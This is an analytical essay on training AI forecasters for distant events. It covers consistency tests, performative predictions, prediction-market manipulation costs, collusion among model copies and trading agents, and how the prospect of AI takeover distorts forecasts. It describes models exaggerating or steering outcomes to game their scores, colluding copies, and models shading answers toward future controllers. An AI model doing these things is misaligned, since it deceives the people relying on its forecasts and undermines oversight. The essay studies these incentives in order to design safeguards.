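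People's forecasts for different horizons also fit together imperfectly. If an event has a 10% chance in every five-year period, independently of the others, its chance within 25 years is 1 − 0.9⁵ = 41%. In the study by Tetlock and colleagues, most forecasters who started at 10% or more raised their forecasts for longer horizons by less than this formula implies. The nuclear specialists, who were also the most accurate on nuclear questions, came closest to it. Lower figures can still be consistent, because the risk may fall over time, but it would be a contradiction to give an event a smaller chance within 25 years than within ten.

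### Predictable revisions

Forecasts made at different dates can be inconsistent too. Augenblick and Rabin's test, which compares how far probabilities move with how much uncertainty falls, follows from the martingale property in one line. If π is today's probability, π′ is tomorrow's and π′ averages π, then

E[(π′ − π)²] = E[π′²] − π² = π(1 − π) − E[π′(1 − π′)].

The left side is the expected movement and the right side is the expected fall in uncertainty. Neither side includes the outcome, so a developer could ask a model about thousands of distant events every month and apply the test long before any of them resolve.

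With language models, randomness in the answers can look like overreaction. Suppose each monthly answer includes an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.05. Each revision then contains two errors, which add 2 × 0.05² = 0.005 to the movement. Over twelve revisions they add 0.06, compared with a total uncertainty of 0.21 for an event with a forecast probability of 0.30. Averaging 16 answers each month would reduce the 0.06 to about 0.004. The test can also miss the growing conviction that He and colleagues measured if other errors offset it, so a developer should apply their method as well.

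A developer can apply the same idea to a market price before using it as a stand-in. Vatsal's model disagreed with Kalshi's prices a week before the earnings calls, and the prices then moved about a third of the way towards the model. Those price changes were therefore partly predictable, and the outcomes justified them. For a question about 2060, prices could instead move predictably towards a popular but mistaken view.

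### Consistent and wrong

A model can pass all these tests without being able to predict the future. It could generate one detailed history of the next 35 years and always give 100% to everything that happens in it and 0% to everything else. Its answers would obey every rule of probability, and its revisions would all be zero. A reward for consistency alone could therefore produce such a model, so the reward needs an anchor for the same reason that a chain of forecasts does.

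Removing a contradiction helps, but often only a little. If P(A) and P(not A) add up to 1 + s, subtracting s/2 from each lowers the sum of their Brier scores by s²/2, whether or not A happens. Answers of 0.30 and 0.80 become 0.25 and 0.75, and the average score improves by 0.0025. If A is fusion reaching 1% and its real probability is 0.05, each corrected answer is still off by 0.20. That error adds an expected 0.04 to each question's Brier score, which is 16 times the improvement from the correction.

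## When the forecaster can move what it is scored against

Publishing a respected model's forecast can change the market price or panel opinion it is scored against. Suppose the consensus probability of fusion in 2060 would otherwise be 0.50. A developer publishes a model's forecast of 0.70, which pulls the consensus a fifth of the way towards it, to 0.54. The model's Brier penalty against the consensus falls from (0.70 − 0.50)² = 0.040 to (0.70 − 0.54)² = 0.026, although its forecast is no more accurate.

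### How influence changes the best report

Let m be the consensus the model expects if nobody reads its forecast, and let λ be the share of the distance by which a published report r pulls the consensus. The consensus is then m + λ(r − m). Apart from noise, the expected penalty is

(1 − λ)²(r − m)².

This penalty is still lowest at r = m, so a model that only minimizes the penalty has no reason to change its report. But influence reduces the penalty for errors. At λ = 0.2, a report a given distance from m receives 64% of the normal penalty, and at λ = 0.8 it receives 4%. At λ = 1, every report gets a perfect score.

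The best report does change if the model also gains from a higher consensus, perhaps because it owns contracts or because earlier training left it with a preference for optimism. If a consensus of C is worth an extra b × C to the model, its best report is

r = m + bλ / [2(1 − λ)²].

The table uses m = 0.50 and b = 0.1, so that raising the consensus by 0.10 is worth 0.01.

| Influence λ | Best report | Resulting consensus |
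|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.506 | 0.501 |
| 0.2 | 0.516 | 0.503 |
| 0.5 | 0.600 | 0.550 |
| 0.8 | 1.000 | 0.900 |

The distortion grows much faster than the influence, because more influence makes exaggeration both more effective and cheaper.

Mark-to-market rewards can create this motive even if the model has no outside preference. Suppose the price is P, the model has no information that would move it, and the reward is the trading profit on 2(r − P) contracts, where r is the model's report. If the report itself moves the price by λ(r − P), the profit is 2λ(r − P)², which is positive for any report other than P. With P = 0.50 and λ = 0.2, a report of 0.70 earns 0.016 and a report of 1.00 earns 0.10. Subtracting (r − P)² from the reward, which the developer should do anyway, turns this profit into a loss if λ is below 0.5.

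Even after that correction, a model with real information scores best by exaggerating it. If the price is 0.40 and the model predicts it would reach 0.52 without the model's influence, the best report at λ = 0.2 is 0.56. The reward compares the report with the old price, and pulling the new price further from 0.40 makes the old price score worse.

### Pushing the price in a thin market

A model that can trade can move the market price without persuading anyone. On Manifold, an algorithm sets the price from its stock of "yes" and "no" contracts. If it holds 1,000 of each, the price is 0.50, and raising it to 0.54 takes about $83 (treating Manifold's currency as dollars). That buys about 161 "yes" contracts, which are worth about $80 if the event's true probability is 0.50, so the expected cost of the manipulation is only about $3.

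Other traders may take months to fully reverse such a purchase. In *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) randomly assigned 817 Manifold markets to have their price pushed up by 5 percentage points, pushed down by 5 points or left alone. Prices moved back towards their old values, mostly in the first week, but the effect was still visible after 60 days. A smaller follow-up with a currency redeemable for dollars gave broadly similar results.

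Manipulated prices may last partly because traders treat the price as evidence, so a false price changes what they believe. Markets with more traders, more activity or a matching market on another platform were harder to move. Rasooly and Rozzi suspect that their manipulations lasted partly because the price changes were small enough to look plausible.

Long-dated markets have few of these protections. Unless they pay enough interest, they attract little money, as in Maresca's simulations, and traders have little reason to correct a wrong price. If everyone considers an event 5% likely, a manipulator could move the price of a 30-year contract on it from 0.05 to 0.50, and traders might not correct it for decades.

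### Panels that read the model's forecasts

If half of a panel reads the model's forecast and those readers move 40% of the way towards it, the panel's average moves a fifth of the way. Panel members should give weight to the forecasts of a model with a good record, and more weight as the record improves. But this makes the panel less useful as a check on the model and, by the formula above, shrinks the model's penalty for disagreeing with the panel.

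A model can also influence a panel through its arguments. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll et al.) shows that current training techniques can give AI systems an incentive to shift people's preferences toward ones that are easier to satisfy. A forecaster trained on a panel's opinion has a similar incentive to write whatever persuades the panel. Showing the panel only a probability, without the reasoning, would limit this influence, but it would also hide any good evidence the model had found.

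### Collusion among copies

A model has the most influence over its peers when they are copies of it, because an update that changes one copy's answers changes them all. If two copies answer independently and their answers have a variance of σ², their expected squared difference is 2σ², whatever the average answer is. The developer can therefore raise the reward by making the model's answers less variable, but the reward does not depend on whether they settle on 0.05 or 0.90.

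Copies can also coordinate deliberately. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, gave people and 16 language models open-ended tasks, such as naming a city. When the goal was to match a partner they couldn't communicate with, copies of the same model gave the same answer 72% of the time, compared with 31% for pairs of people. When the goal was to differ, copies still matched 27% of the time and people only 4%. Telling a model that its partner was "another person" instead of an identical copy had little effect.

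Naming cities is much easier than forecasting, but the result matters for peer prediction, whose uninformative equilibria are less of a threat if forecasters can't tell which one their peers will choose. Copies seem unusually good at guessing this.

Experiments on pricing suggest that models can sustain such an arrangement. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of trading agents, reports that language models setting prices for competing firms have reached prices above the competitive level without being told to collude. Reading their reasoning isn't enough to detect this, because even the model whose stated reasoning was most faithful kept prices too high. Most of this evidence comes from simulated markets. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) found that sellers colluded more when they could message one another. They often made less profit overall when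 they did, so the collusion wasn't especially skilful.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

Tying the reward to the real outcome removes the incentive to influence a price or panel, but a published forecast can also change the outcome. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) prove in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that when this happens, a proper scoring rule no longer guarantees an accurate forecast.

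Suppose investors in fusion read the model's forecast. If it says 0.30, the probability of fusion reaching 1% of electricity in 2060 is 0.30, so the forecast is accurate. Any other forecast r changes investment and moves the probability to

f = 0.30 + α(r − 0.30),

where α measures the influence. The expected Brier score is f(1 − f) + (r − f)². The forecaster can now lower the first term, the uncertainty of the event itself, by pushing the event closer to certainty, and it does best by accepting some inaccuracy in return.

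| Influence α | Best-scoring report | Probability it produces | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.275 | 0.298 | 0.023 |
| 0.2 | 0.233 | 0.287 | 0.053 |
| 0.3 | 0.150 | 0.255 | 0.105 |
| 0.4 | 0.000 | 0.180 | 0.180 |

At α = 0.2, the model improves its expected score from 0.210 to 0.207 by understating the chance of fusion, and the understated forecast also makes fusion slightly less likely.

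Oesterheld and colleagues also show that under the Brier score, the error is at most α times the distance between the forecast and 0.50, so it is small if the forecast has little influence or is close to 0.50. For yes-or-no questions, other proper rules can make the error as small as the developer likes. But these rules have to make accuracy exponentially more important at some probabilities than at others, and a model trained on them might forecast badly where accuracy has little effect on the score. For questions with three or more possible outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

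The way the developer trains the model may matter more than the choice of scoring rule. Under suitable conditions, repeated training tends towards an accurate forecast if each update treats the event's probability as fixed and the new forecast influences the world only afterwards. The usual reinforcement learning method partly works this way. It compares several answers to the same question against the same outcome, so an answer that changed the outcome gains little over the others.

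Still, a model could learn to steer outcomes without any direct reward for it. In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson (2024) points out that a model trained only on past questions, which it couldn't influence, might behave differently once it knows that people act on its answers. If it has learned to choose the forecast with the best expected score, it could start taking its own influence into account.

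Accurate forecasts can do harm too. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper publishes an AI's forecast of a bank run, and readers use it to decide whether to withdraw their money. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each be accurate once published. The expected Brier penalty is 0.24 at 60% but 0.09 at both 10% and 90%, so the score gives the AI no reason to choose 10%, which would probably save the bank, over 90%.

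Arun describes a similar trap for AI companies. Several of them ask a forecasting system whether their rivals will stick to cautious release schedules over the next six months. The system predicts that competition will make most of them speed up. Each company decides that it can't risk being the only one going slowly, so it speeds up, and the forecast comes true. A forecast of continued caution might have been just as accurate. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that people who ask about future risks usually want the opposite effect, a warning that lets them prevent the predicted outcome.

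### How much of the trading is automated

AI's influence on a market depends partly on how much of the trading it does. Bitquery's *How much of Polymarket is bots?* (2026) examined 1.65 billion trades on Polymarket from September 2025 to August 2026. It counted accounts as automated if they had placed orders in all 24 hours of at least one day and typically waited less than a minute between orders. These accounts were 0.5% of the total, but they placed 63% of the trades and accounted for 28% of the money traded. Their monthly share of the money rose from about 16% in September to about 29% in July. By August, nearly half of the money traded had an automated account on at least one side.

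Automation was less common in trades that took longer to pay out:

| Time left when the trade took place | Automated share of money |
|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 55.3% |
| 1 hour to a day | 26.1% |
| More than a week | 16.2% |

Another count, 0xinsider's *880 Bots, 9,702 Humans*, covers only accounts that had traded in at least ten markets. It attributes $16.6 billion of trading (46%) to bots and $19.6 billion to people.

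Neither count measures how much trading language models do. Many of the fast accounts probably run simple programs that react to prices. Bitquery's test would also count a language model as a person if it studied a question and traded once a day. *Prediction Arena* (2026) let language models search the web and trade on Kalshi and Polymarket by themselves, and Finance Magnates' *Prediction Markets Are Turning Into a Bot Playground* describes Polystrat, an AI agent that trades on Polymarket for its owner around the clock. People may also take their estimates from a chatbot and place the bets themselves, which no trading record would show.

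Nobody seems to have published what share of long-dated prices depends on language models. That share is probably rising, since the best bots now compete with professional forecasters. Ballestero and colleagues also cite field evidence from cryptocurrency markets that access to generative AI has made traders behave more alike.

### Training on a consensus that models helped to form

If AI systems help to set a price and developers then train new models on it, errors can pass from one generation of models to the next. Suppose AI systems have a weight of s in the consensus, and people who form their estimates independently have the rest. Each generation of models learns the previous consensus and adds a small error of its own, d, always in the same direction. Over many generations, the gap between the consensus and the independent people's estimate settles at

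sd / (1 − s).

With d = 0.02, the gap depends on s as follows:

| Weight of AI systems in the consensus | Eventual gap |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.005 |
| 50% | 0.020 |
| 80% | 0.080 |
| 90% | 0.180 |

The loop does little harm while people dominate the market, but it does a great deal of harm once they no longer do. The gap is even larger if people look at the price before making their own estimates. When the AI forecasts have 100% of the weight, the consensus drifts by 0.02 with every generation because nothing holds it in place.

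For short-term questions, outcomes correct the drift, because traders who follow a mistaken consensus lose money and developers see their models' scores get worse. For a question about 2060, neither happens in time. The loop also makes the error harder to notice. If the market, a panel and three companies' models all put fusion at 0.40, four of the five forecasts may have been copied from the first, even though they look independent.

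### Who will control the reward

A promise to score a forecast in 2061 depends on the present developer, or a successor with the same aims, still controlling the reward then. For most questions, such as whether fusion will succeed, the outcome has little to do with who runs the scoring program. Doubt about who will control the reward therefore weakens the incentive to be accurate without changing which forecast has the highest expected reward.

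Forecasts about AI are different, because the event itself may decide who controls the reward. Suppose a model gives a 20% chance to AI systems taking control from people by 2045. If that happens, the developer won't be there to score the forecast. The model can therefore expect a score only if it doesn't happen, and the best report is 0%. More generally, if the event has a probability of q, and k is the chance that the developer still controls the reward when the event happens, the best report is

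kq / (kq + 1 − q).

With q = 0.20 and k = 0.5, this is 11%. The formula assumes that the developer keeps control if the event doesn't happen.

The distortion could be worse if someone else takes over the reward. Arun warns that a model might then give the answers it predicts the later controllers will favour. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, which describes its analysis as speculative, argues that whoever ends up with power, whether people or AI systems, could reward models for having helped them earlier, using few of their resources. A model that responds to such distant rewards might serve their interests even if nobody has contacted it. The worry doesn't apply to a model that responds only to rewards due within the month.

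This gives developers a reason not to make models care about distant rewards, even though such rewards would suit distant questions. Redwood Research recommends that only a minority of a model's incentives be long-term. Arun suggests ending chains of forecasts with early signs that safeguards are failing. A sign that appears just before control is lost would come too late, because whoever takes control could still change the last model's reward.

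### Hiding forecasts and choosing peers at random

The simplest remedy is to keep a forecast private until after its scoring date. If the stand-in is next month's market price, the developer has to wait only a month, and most forecasts made during training never reach the public. The developer also has to keep other copies of the model from publishing forecasts of the same event during that time, because those forecasts can move the price that the private one is scored against.

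In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) propose a version that works for outcomes too. The system hides a small, random share of the answers from everybody, and scores and rewards only those. The model can't tell which answers will stay hidden, so its best policy is always to forecast what would happen if nobody read its answer.

If the system hides 1% of its answers, the other 99% provide no training signal, and a hidden forecast about 2060 has to stay hidden until 2061. The developer also can't ask a second model the same question and read its answer instead, because the first model could anticipate this and account for the second model's influence.

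The forecasts also describe a world in which nobody reads them. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small network to predict the profits of 26 invented companies, where publishing a prediction raised the company's profit. The network's hidden predictions became almost perfectly accurate. For one company, it correctly predicted a profit of 6 if the prediction stayed hidden, but publishing the prediction raised the profit to 7.8. A government may want to know how likely a disaster is if nobody reads the warning, but an investor in fusion wants the probability given that other investors have read the forecast too.

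Another option is to ask for a separate forecast for each way people might respond. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives the example of a government that imposes social distancing if many COVID-19 cases are forecast, but not if few are. Cases stay low with distancing and become numerous without it, so either forecast will be wrong. Separate forecasts of cases with and without distancing can both be right, provided the forecasts affect cases only through the government's decision.

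But ordinary scoring rules can still reward a model for steering that decision. Suppose a government will choose whichever policy the model rates more likely to succeed. Policy A has a 50% chance of success and policy B has a 25% chance. If the model reports both honestly, the government chooses A and the model's expected log penalty is 0.69. If it instead reports 20% for A, the government chooses B and the expected penalty falls to 0.56, because B's outcome is easier to predict.

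Hudson removes this incentive by having two or more models forecast every option and subtracting the average of the others' scores from each model's own. A more predictable policy then raises every model's raw score equally, so none gains from steering the choice towards it. The proof assumes all the models know the true probabilities, and the experiments used a toy environment. The method also works only if forecasts affect the outcome solely through the choice of policy. If a forecast moves the target directly, comparing scores encourages exaggeration, as the mark-to-market example showed.

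The developer can guard against collusion by choosing the reference forecaster at random after the reports are in. How well this works depends on who is in the pool. Suppose a quarter of the pool are copies that always report 0.90, while the others honestly report 0.30. The expected reference report is 0.25 × 0.90 + 0.75 × 0.30 = 0.45, so a copy does best by abandoning 0.90. If the whole pool consists of copies, random selection has no effect. As long as any colluding copies remain, honest forecasters also have a reason to report somewhat higher probabilities than they believe.

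Bringing in new forecasters can break up collusion, at least in simulated price-setting. In a small pilot for *Sticky Collusion* (2026), copies of GPT-6-Luna ran pairs of competing firms, and three of five pairs began to collude. Colluding pairs that stayed together kept their prices in the collusive range in all 30 of the later periods. When a fresh copy replaced one member, prices were in that range in only 9 of 30. Collusion ended because the newcomers set even higher prices, not because competition returned. In a second pilot, with five sellers in an auction, sellers whose memory had been wiped read the public record of trades and matched the existing price. A developer who rotates forecasters would therefore have to hide earlier forecasts from the new ones, which rules out designs such as the self-resolving market, where each forecaster learns from those who came before.
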